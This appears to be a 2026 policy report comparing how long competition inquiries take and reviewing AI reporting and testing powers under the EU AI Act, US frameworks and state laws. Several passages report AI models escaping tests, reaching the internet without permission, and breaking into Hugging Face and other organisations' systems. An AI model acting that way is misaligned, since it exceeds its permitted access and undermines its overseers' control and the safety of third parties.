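| One order, September 2025 | End of October 2025 | How developers isolated tests and handled alerts | No incident with a known date had yet occurred |
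| Quarterly reports | 30 April 2026 | The January incident at Anthropic | Over four months before Anthropic published it |
| Quarterly reports | 30 July 2026 | OpenAI's warnings in May and June | Four weeks before OpenAI's technical report, but after the breach |
| Monthly reports | 15 June 2026 | OpenAI's first warnings, in late May | About a month before Hugging Face reported the breach |

These are best cases, because Anthropic did not know about the January incident and could have reported it in April only if the FTC had required a search of its transcripts. Such a search was feasible, since Anthropic took a week to find and publish the first three incidents. But that search missed the fourth, so an honest sworn answer based on it would have been wrong.

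The wording of the questions would have mattered just as much. In May, OpenAI's team saw agents online without permission. A request for "security breaches" would probably have missed this, because the team may not have regarded it as a breach. A request for every case of unauthorised internet access would have covered it, but the drafter would have had to think of that danger first. In its detailed chatbot order, the FTC did not ask about models that evade controls.

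A broader question would need less foresight. The FTC could have asked companies to report every occasion on which staff considered stopping a test because of a model's behaviour. OpenAI would then have had to report the 27 June alert, but a monthly report would have arrived in mid-July, too late to help Hugging Face. The same question to Anthropic would have missed all four of its incidents, because nobody had noticed them. A federal mandate announced in October 2026 now requires AI companies to give immediate notice of incidents, but they can report only the incidents they notice.

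Early information might not have prevented the breach either. OpenAI's staff knew far more about the evaluation than the FTC would have learned from a monthly report, and they let it continue. The FTC would have had to recognise the significance of a few lines in a long document within weeks, and it would have had no power under section 6(b) to halt the test.

The stronger argument for a standing inquiry is that it could have alerted the other developers. Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and Meta's disclosure followed within weeks. If OpenAI had reported its agents' behaviour in mid-June, the FTC could have asked every other developer to check for the same thing without identifying OpenAI. Anthropic might then have begun its search five weeks sooner. If its models had already entered the three organisations' systems by then, those organisations could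 have found out around the end of June instead of the end of July.

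## How long inquiries take and what has followed from them

Most general inquiries take between one and four years, and any new law or change in companies' conduct usually comes later. In the AI incidents of 2026, a warning would have been useful only if it had arrived within weeks. Some inquiries have still achieved a great deal, mainly where the authority found a flaw in a rule that was still in force when it published its report.

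### A study that led to a new law

The FTC's study of generic drugs is probably its most successful use of the 6(b) order. A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug and usually costs much less. Under the Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984, a company can apply to sell a generic before the brand-name drug's patents expire, by arguing that the patents are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. Two provisions of this law were open to abuse:

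- If the brand-name company promptly sues the applicant, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally cannot approve the generic for up to 30 months. A brand-name company could register another patent during that time, sue again and get a second 30-month stay.
- The first generic applicant gets 180 days on the market before the FDA can approve later applicants. A brand-name company could pay the first applicant to postpone its launch. The 180 days then did not start, and every later applicant had to wait.

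The FTC had already taken action against several companies over such agreements. It explains in its report on the study that it wanted to find out whether this conduct was isolated or typical. Enforcement cases cannot show this, because they cover only the companies that an authority has chosen to pursue. In the study plan published that February, the FTC (2001) mostly proposed to count things, such as how often brand-name companies sued and how often generic companies used the 180-day provision.

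The study ran from April 2001 to 30 July 2002, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Report Recommends Changes in Hatch-Waxman Law* (2002), and the FTC sent orders to nearly 80 companies. The FTC found that, for 72% of the drugs it examined, the brand-name company had sued the first generic applicant. Generic companies won 73% of the cases that courts had decided. That figure excludes the many cases that settled, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the disputed patents were weak.

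The FTC (2002) told Congress in October that brand-name companies had obtained more than one stay in only eight instances. Those instances still showed that companies were using the loophole, and the FTC recommended a simple remedy, a limit of one stay per generic application. It also wanted brand-name and generic companies to send certain agreements between them to the FTC and the Department of Justice.

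The FTC shared early findings before it published its final report. Senator John McCain and other sponsors of a bill on generic drugs asked about the study while it was under way. HBW Insight reports that the FTC answered on 30 April with "tentative observations" from its first look at the data. The Senate passed the bill the day after the final report came out, but the House did not. The FTC's chairman presented the findings to senators the following June, in *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris* (2003).

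In December 2003, Congress included both recommendations, in substance, in a large Medicare law. The process had taken 32 months. Drug prices were already a political issue and a bill was already before the Senate, so the study was not the only cause. But the FTC had proposed these two specific changes, which is about as clear a link between an inquiry and a law as one can expect. Because companies must now file their agreements, the FTC no longer needs a new study to see them.

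### Studies that changed little

The FTC's study of patent assertion entities had a much weaker effect. The FTC launched it in September 2013, but McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Report on Patent Assertion Entities Recommends Patent Litigation Reform* says the research began only a year later because the agency first needed clearance for its questions. The FTC published its report in October 2016. It covered 22 firms, 327 affiliates and more than 2,100 related entities that held patents, using data from 2009 to 2014.

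The FTC found two kinds of business. Some firms negotiated licences for large portfolios of patents, often without suing anyone. Others sued first and settled quickly, often for less than the defendant would have spent fighting the case. The second group brought 96% of the lawsuits in the study but earned only about a fifth of the revenue. The FTC recommended changes to court procedure to discourage nuisance lawsuits, but Congress has not enacted them.

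By then the data were about two years old. In a speech two weeks after publication, FTC commissioner Ohlhausen (2016) also covered later events, because those two years had been "unusually eventful on the patent front". In June 2014, for example, the Supreme Court had made many software patents easier to challenge. The FTC's data ended too early to show how the firms had adapted.

The recommendations also divided experts. In the ABA Section of Antitrust Law's *Commentary on the FTC's Recently Released Study on Patent Assertion Entities* (2016), Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, and the judge Douglas Ginsburg call the study a "cautionary tale" about unsupported policy recommendations. Robin Feldman's article in the same issue is titled "Lifting the Veil". Both views are reasonable. The FTC had planned a descriptive case study, which could show how these firms made money but not whether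 they did more harm than good overall.

In the same planning document, *Collection of Information Methodology*, the FTC stated that every recipient of its earlier 6(b) orders had responded. Companies evidently take the orders seriously despite the small fines, though responses can still be late or incomplete.

The next study addressed gaps in the FTC's own knowledge of acquisitions. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the authorities before completing larger mergers. In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the acquisitions they had made between 2010 and 2019 without such a notification. It published the results on 15 September 2021 as *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019*.

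The FTC counted 616 transactions worth at least $1 million, excluding patent purchases and deals to hire a company's staff. Of these, 94 were above the size at which companies must usually report a deal. Deals above that size can lawfully go unreported because the rules have other criteria and exemptions. *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021) acknowledges that the FTC "does not always know about all of the transactions that it should".

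Two other commissioners suggested changing how the FTC interpreted the notification rules, and possibly the Act itself, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions* (2021). Congress has not lowered the size thresholds. But the data were sound, and because they covered past acquisitions, they did not go out of date while the FTC worked on them.

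The study of social media and video streaming took longest. The FTC sent orders to nine companies in December 2020 and published its staff report on 19 September 2024. In that time Facebook renamed itself Meta, and Twitter changed both its owner and its name. According to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Staff Report on Data Practices of Social Media* (2024), the main findings were that the companies collected and kept large amounts of data about people and did too little to protect users, especially children and teenagers.

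Much of this was familiar by 2024. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), Bedoya considered many of the findings new but acknowledged that journalists, campaigners and security researchers had reached similar conclusions. He saw a benefit in having everything in one place, backed by the FTC's expertise. That benefit is real but modest for almost four years' work.

FTC staff called on Congress to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law, a recommendation that Holyoak (2024) questioned in a separate statement. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026. The agency tightened its rule on children's online privacy in January 2025, but it had started that revision in 2019, before the study began.

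### Publishing before the end

An authority can reduce the delay by publishing part of its findings early. The FTC tried this with pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers, negotiate prices with drug makers and decide how much pharmacies receive. The FTC began studying the six largest in June 2022 and released a first interim report on 9 July 2024, after a 4–1 vote. Covington's *Federal Trade Commission Asserts Significant Anticompetitive Harms in Interim Staff Report* (2024) describes the report's central claim that mergers had given a few of these companies power over drug prices and over pharmacies they did not own.

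Critics complained that the first report lacked empirical analysis. The FTC supplied it in a second report on 14 January 2025 (Mondaq, *PBM Policy and Legislative Update*, 2025). The most widely reported finding was that pharmacies belonging to the three largest pharmacy benefit managers marked up certain specialty drugs by $7.3 billion over their estimated cost between 2017 and 2022 (Pharmacy Times, 2025, citing Reuters).

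The managers were partly to blame for the delay. In a statement on the second report, Ferguson (2025) quotes the then chair, Lina Khan, on "failures by the study's respondents to timely provide the requested information". Some companies still had not handed over everything two years after receiving compulsory orders. A frontier AI developer with good lawyers could presumably delay an inquiry in the same way.

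The study contributed to a lawsuit and to legislation. In September 2024 the FTC sued the three largest pharmacy benefit managers over insulin prices, and one of them, Express Scripts, settled in February 2026. Congress passed new restrictions on the managers that same month, but it had debated such restrictions for years, so the FTC deserves only part of the credit. Four and a half years after starting the study, the FTC does not appear to have published a final report.

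The FTC's study of surveillance pricing, the use of personal data such as a shopper's location or browsing history to set individual prices, produced findings sooner. The FTC sent orders in July 2024 to eight firms that sell pricing services to retailers and other businesses, and published its first findings on 17 January 2025, according to McCarter & English's *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study Finds Personal Data Is Used* (2025). The FTC (2025) said it released them early because of the "time-sensitivity of a quickly moving technological landscape".

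The FTC study's findings were thin. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that staff discussed only hypothetical uses of the technology, and that a companion paper was a roundup of existing articles. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final report. New York passed a law in 2025 requiring businesses to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using personal data, though it is unclear whether the study influenced the law.

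The FTC's letter to Senator McCain is a better example to follow. Staff had data by then, labelled their observations as tentative, and sent them to people already drafting a law.

### The European pharmaceutical inquiry

The European Commission looked into the same problem as the FTC's generic drug study. It wanted to know why some generics were reaching the market late, and why companies were launching fewer new medicines. It opened its sector inquiry on 15 January 2008 and the next day sent inspectors to drug companies without warning. *The outcome of the EC pharmaceutical sector inquiry* (2009) lists Pfizer, Merck, GSK, Novartis and Teva among the companies that the press reported were inspected. The Commission explained that it gave no warning because companies regard papers on patents, lawsuits and settlements as highly confidential and could easily hide or destroy them.

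The European Commission's pharmaceutical sector inquiry used a sample of 219 medicines and covered the years 2000 to 2007 in the 27 countries then in the EU, according to Foley & Lardner's *European Commission Publishes the Final Report on Its Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry* (2009). The Commission questioned 43 brand-name and 27 generic companies in depth. It published preliminary results in November 2008 and its final report on 8 July 2009, a little under 18 months after the inquiry began.

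The main finding was that generics had reached the market about seven months late on average. Pharmafile's *Europe launches pharma competition crackdown* (2009) reports that patients and health systems had paid 20% more than necessary because of these delays. The Commission described a "tool box" of delaying tactics. One was to surround a medicine with patents, in one case as many as 1,300 across the EU. Another was to sue generic companies, though the generic companies won 62% of the cases that reached a final judgment. The FTC had found much the same pattern under a different patent system, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to either inquiry.

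The Commission calculated the 20% figure by estimating what health systems would have paid if generics had arrived as soon as the brand-name drugs lost their protection. But brand-name companies did not cause all of the delay, because generic companies also had to wait for officials to approve their products and set prices. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009), the summary of its press release, describes company practices as "among the causes" and does not rule out flaws in regulation as another.

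The Commission had been less cautious in its preliminary report of November 2008, which drew more than 70 comments. According to Arnold & Porter's *The EC Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry* (2009), critics mainly complained that the Commission was attacking conduct that patent law allowed, ignoring restrictions on competition among generic companies, and underestimating regulatory barriers. Arnold & Porter found the final report "much more balanced". Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Final Report in Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry* (2009) noted that the findings had hardly changed, but the tone was softer and there was more emphasis on reforming regulation. Publishing a draft took the Commission some time but made the final report fairer.

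#### Cases and monitoring

Agence Europe's *Commission keeps up pressure on pharmaceutical sector* (2009) reports that the Commission opened a case against the French company Servier and five generic producers on the day of the final report. Jones Day's *European Commission Sector Inquiry Report Signals Future Antitrust Actions in Pharmaceuticals* (2009) says the inspections that opened the inquiry had already led to several investigations of individual companies. The Commission fined Servier and the generic companies about €428 million in July 2014, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on the main appeals until June 2024, more than 16 years after the inspections.

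Two years after the report, Hall (2011), in *EU Competition Law in the Pharmaceutical Sector*, asked what the Commission had done in practice. Among other things, the Commission monitored patent settlements between brand-name and generic companies, collecting new ones each year. Its main concern was settlements in which the generic company agreed to stay off the market and received something valuable in return. These made up about 22% of settlements in the period the inquiry covered, but only about 3% in 2010.

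Companies had therefore changed their behaviour before the Commission fined anyone over the settlements it had studied. Some may have found subtler ways to pay for a delay, so the true fall in such deals was perhaps smaller. Still, the inquiry had its quickest effect by letting companies know that the Commission would read their future settlements.

The Commission also used the inquiry to argue for two larger reforms, a single EU patent and a specialised patent court, which took much longer. Both began in June 2023, after decades of negotiation in which the inquiry played a minor part.

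### The UK cloud investigation

The British inquiry into cloud computing is the closest of these cases to AI, because frontier developers rely for computing power on the companies it examined. It took 34 months across two stages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began a market study in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA for a market investigation a year later. According to its case page, *Cloud services market investigation*, the CMA extended its deadline by four months and published its final decision on 31 July 2025, four days before the new deadline.

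The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) puts British spending on cloud services at £10.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure, and both had earned well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. The independent group that ran the investigation found three harms to competition:

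- The market was highly concentrated and new providers found it hard to enter.
- Customers faced technical obstacles and "egress fees", which are charges for moving data out of a cloud, if they wanted to switch or use several providers.
- Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage. For some Microsoft software, AWS and Google could pay Microsoft more than some customers paid to use it on Microsoft's own cloud.

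After a 22-month investigation, the group's main recommendation was that the CMA's board consider opening two more, into whether to give Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services. This designation, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, lets the CMA write binding rules for a powerful digital company and adjust them over time. The group could have imposed remedies itself, but it considered designation the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found.

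The 2024 Act grew partly out of a twelve-month market study of online platforms and digital advertising, which the CMA finished in July 2020. The CMA recommended a new system of rules for the largest digital companies, and Parliament passed the Act almost four years later.

#### What the CMA had done by late 2026

The board took nearly eight months to decide on the cloud recommendation. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, left the CMA in January 2026. *Why the CMA must act now on cloud*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, attributes his departure to frustration at "glacially slow progress".

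In March the board declined to open the two investigations for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls a surprise. The board relied on voluntary steps by the companies, described in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies promised to give British customers at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge when switching, to lower the charges for using several clouds at once, and to connect their data centres directly to rivals' data centres. The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. The CMA started that investigation on 14 May.

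AWS and Microsoft have kept at least some of their promises. The CMA's October review found that both had dropped their switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across different clouds. In November it began collecting evidence on this from software developers, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and it plans another review in spring 2027.

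The EU deserves some of the credit for these changes. Microsoft had already cut its charges for using several clouds in September 2025, in line with the EU's Data Act, and applied the cut in Britain too.

The first binding change would come more than four years after Ofcom began its study. In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Any rules on licensing would need a separate process after that.

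The cloud investigation also shows how quickly a finding about AI can become outdated. In July 2025 the group concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics in cloud services", though it expected AI to become more important. By March 2026, the CMA's board was describing the spread of AI into workplace software as "a pivotal moment for the sector". The two statements concern different markets, and both may have been correct when the CMA published them, but anyone who relied on the first for long would have been badly prepared for the change described in the second.

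### How authorities estimate the benefits

Competition authorities often put a price on the good they do. The British government, for example, has expected the CMA to save consumers at least ten times what it costs to run. The basic calculation multiplies three quantities:

*benefit* = *annual spending affected* × *fall in price* × *number of years*

The first quantity is usually known, but the other two are often assumptions, and they make a large difference. For cloud services, the CMA supposed as an illustration that prices were 5% above competitive levels. On spending of £10.5 billion a year, customers would then overpay by £500 million (£10.5 billion − £10.5 billion ÷ 1.05). With an excess of 1%, they would overpay by about £104 million. The CMA did not estimate that prices actually were 5% too high.

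In its 2016 investigation of the energy market, the CMA estimated that households had overpaid by about £1.4 billion a year between 2012 and 2015. The estimate depended on the CMA's view of what a competitive price would have been, which several former energy regulators rejected. Members of the investigation group also disagreed over how many households needed a price cap. The group imposed a cap for customers with prepayment meters, and Parliament extended the idea to millions more in 2018.

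Evaluations carried out after a remedy are more reliable because researchers can measure what happened. In 2009 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, required the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports. BAA fought the decision in court and completed the last sale in 2013. In 2016 the CMA evaluated the break-up and estimated that its benefits to passengers would reach about £870 million by 2020.

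The CMA's evaluation is good evidence that the break-up helped passengers, but weaker evidence of how much. The sales were an unusually clear event, and other airports offered a comparison. But air travel was also recovering from a recession, part of the £870 million was a forecast, and the CMA was judging a decision by its own predecessor.

Market studies are harder to evaluate because they usually end in advice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has surveyed competition authorities about how they use market studies. The answers are useful for learning which powers authorities have and how they choose subjects, but less useful for judging results, because each authority is describing its own work and a government that accepts a recommendation may have planned the change anyway. The OECD's 2018 guide sensibly advises authorities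 to evaluate their studies afterwards, but it is much harder to check whether the advice in a study did any good than whether the government followed it.

The effects of an inquiry into frontier AI would be even harder to measure. If the inquiry helped to prevent a disaster, there would be no prices to compare from before and after, and sceptics could always argue that the disaster would not have happened even without it.

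### The durations compared

The table gives the time from the public start of each inquiry to its report. For the unfinished studies, it gives the time to the first findings or to early December 2026.

| Inquiry | Start | Report | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: generic drugs | April 2001 | July 2002 | 15 |
| European Commission: pharmaceuticals | January 2008 | July 2009 | 18 |
| FTC: patent assertion entities | September 2013 | October 2016 | 36 |
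| FTC: unreported technology acquisitions | February 2020 | September 2021 | 19 |
| FTC: social media and video streaming | December 2020 | September 2024 | 45 |
| FTC: pharmacy benefit managers | June 2022 | Interim reports in July 2024 and January 2025 | 25 to the first |
| Ofcom and CMA: cloud services | October 2022 | July 2025 | 34 |
| CMA: foundation models | May 2023 | September 2023 | 4.5 |
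| FTC: AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |
| FTC: surveillance pricing | July 2024 | First findings in January 2025 | 6 to the first |
| FTC: companion chatbots | September 2025 | None yet | Almost 15 so far |

The eight finished inquiries took a median of about 18 months. The true median for inquiries of this kind is probably higher, because two of the three unfinished ones have already lasted more than two years. Ferguson's estimate that a 6(b) study usually takes five years looks too high for the five finished 6(b) studies in the table, which took between 12 and 45 months, but the pharmacy study may still take that long.

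The length of an inquiry probably depends more on the kind of question asked than on the number of companies. The FTC's inquiry into nearly 80 drug companies took 15 months, while its inquiry into nine social media companies took 45. The drug companies had to supply details of particular lawsuits and agreements, which staff could count. The social media companies had to explain their data practices in general, and staff had to interpret each company's answer separately. An authority that needs results quickly should therefore ask for information it can count.

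### What happens to AI during an inquiry

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that month. That is about one every 12 days. A developer that kept up this pace would release about 45 models during a typical 18-month inquiry, 30 during a study as long as the FTC's on AI partnerships, and 11 during a review as short as the CMA's of foundation models.

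The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, because autumn 2026 was unusually busy and developers often release cheaper or faster models that are no more capable than their best. But even if each leading developer replaced its strongest public model only every three months, an 18-month inquiry would span six generations from each developer, or 30 from five developers. A report on the first generation would still look outdated. OpenAI's main model was GPT-5 when the FTC sent out its chatbot orders in September 2025. The company has since reached GPT-6.2, and the FTC has not yet reported.

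Some findings would survive the wait much better than others:

| Finding | Likely state after 18 months |
|---|---|
| What the best model can do | Out of date |
| How well a particular safeguard works | Doubtful, since both the safeguard and the methods of attack will have changed |
| How a company tests models and who approves a release | Often still valid, but worth checking |
| Contracts, ownership and financial incentives | Mostly valid |
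| Dated records of past tests, incidents and computing use | Still valid as history, and useful for measuring trends |

Companies can change their practices quickly. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements soon after journalists exposed them, and any developer may rewrite its testing rules after an accident. An authority should therefore ask when each practice began and whether the company plans to change it. Incentives usually last longer. A developer that must spend billions with one cloud company will still have to after several new models have come out, and one that fears losing customers to a faster rival will probably still fear that too.

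Test results that show a danger also tend to stay relevant longer than reassuring ones. If a 2026 model could help a novice make a biological weapon, later models from the same developer probably can too, unless the developer has removed the ability or blocked access to it. A finding that a model gave no dangerous help applies only to that model, with the tools and instructions that the testers used, and may not hold for the next release. An authority that publishes such a finding should name the model and the date of the test in the same sentence, so that readers don't apply it to newer models.

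## Standing reporting duties and tests of models

Governments can get more up-to-date evidence than a general inquiry provides by giving developers a standing duty to report or by testing the models themselves. The European Union can now do both. Several American states require reports. The US federal government and the UK mostly rely on tests that developers agree to, though the US tests are less voluntary than they appear.

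### The EU's powers to question and to test

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider, normally the model's developer, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The AI Office can therefore ask how a developer protects its model weights without having to link the question to a market problem.

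*Article 91* of the Act allows the European Commission to request the documents a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

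*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, which none of the general inquiry powers of competition authorities clearly allow. After consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office can test a model if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can probably start a systemic risk investigation without a formal alert from the scientific panel, because Article 92 says "in particular following" such an alert. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the alert itself as the second ground.

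The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for the ability to change the state of the system while it runs. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which should stop the provider from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them.

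The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. The rule is sensible, but many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with their developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to refusing to answer, giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as well as to breaches of the Act's other duties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, three times the maximum for a misleading answer in a sector inquiry. The €15 million alternative also gives the Commission some leverage over a laboratory that has investors but few customers, and so little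 turnover.

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Four months of enforcement

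The AI Office could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

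According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the requests covered how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

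The AI Office called each of these a "simple request for information". The term could mislead anyone who knows EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request. Under Article 91, however, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. In other respects the August round looked much like the start of a sector inquiry, because the AI Office questioned a large part of an industry without accusing anyone.

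The next requests were narrower. On 9 October, dpa-AFX reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

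By late November the Commission had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

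The AI Office sent its first questions 22 days after it gained the power to do so, and had sent several rounds to the two companies within about three months, which is fast by the standards of competition authorities. A permanent supervisor does not need to choose a subject, obtain clearance and assemble a team each time. But the AI Office has not published the answers, so outsiders have learned little from them so far.

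As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have evaluated any model under Article 92, and it is still working out how to do so. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November, the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators spend an extended period inside a developer with access like that of employees. The workshop will cover basic questions, such as what evaluators should see, what they may publish, and how long a company may delay publication. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records an earlier workshop on the evaluators' qualifications and independence.

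Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the AI Office to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing use and test results. Relying on those declarations is a weakness, but a unit of 36 people has about one person for each company that received the August requests, and can test only a few models thoroughly.

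#### Incidents that companies do not report

OpenAI notified the EU of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. In May 2026 its models had also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code, but Soares reports that the EU has admitted OpenAI did not submit the report that the AI Act required for that incident.

The AI Office can follow up an omission like this with a request under Article 91, but first it has to learn that something is missing. The tools it has launched for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models may help, since both groups can see things that the provider leaves out.

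#### Models still in testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Commission told Soares that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, the AI Office could ask about a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

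Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. The AI Act is product legislation, built around companies placing products on the market. A model used only inside a laboratory may not count as placed on the market, even if it has broken into someone else's computers. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs, but when he speaks of restricting or recalling models, he means those already on the EU market.

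The Commission has the better argument for models that a company intends to release in Europe, because a duty to assess risks would do little good if it began only on the day of sale. Its case is weaker for models that will never become products. Even where the powers apply, taking a model off the market may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses another.

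### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to some smaller ones trained mainly on biological data. The Department of Commerce began to require reports by 29 January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but published no details of what companies had to report. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for quarterly reports. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order four months later, so the public has little evidence of what the government learned.

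Critics objected that the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considered both arguments dubious, since section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It took more seriously the point that the reports had no end date, unlike the usual one-off surveys. President George H.W. Bush had warned in 1992 that using the section to collect data from companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers.

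Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the Act would be an even weaker basis for compulsory testing. They accept that it lets the government take testimony and inspect books, records and property, but think none of its provisions covers making a company hand over a model. Together, these analyses suggest that a president could probably require a company to report on a model but would struggle to make it hand the model over. No court appears to have ruled on either question.

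#### Voluntary access

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary arrangement instead. The leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, and might agree to do so two or three weeks before each release. In June 2026 an executive order set up a similar "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft of the order had specified 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

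Events in the same month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Under the export rules, showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and a service with millions of users cannot easily check their nationality. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

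*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and adds that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

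The government probably gets to see the models, because a developer that refuses can expect trouble with its next release. The framework is a poor source of evidence for outsiders, who do not know which tests officials run, what result would worry officials, or whether two companies get the same treatment. The FTC, by contrast, publishes the questions in its 6(b) orders even if the answers stay confidential.

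The federal mandate of October 2026 for immediate notice of incidents is closer to an ordinary reporting duty. If the government defended the mandate under section 705, its case would be stronger than for compulsory testing, because a notice is information. A company could still object that the mandate, like Biden's order, uses a power to conduct surveys to impose a permanent reporting duty.

### Three state laws

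State legislatures have written duties specifically for frontier AI, so these duties do not depend on a stretched reading of an older law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois's, the newest.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
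| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

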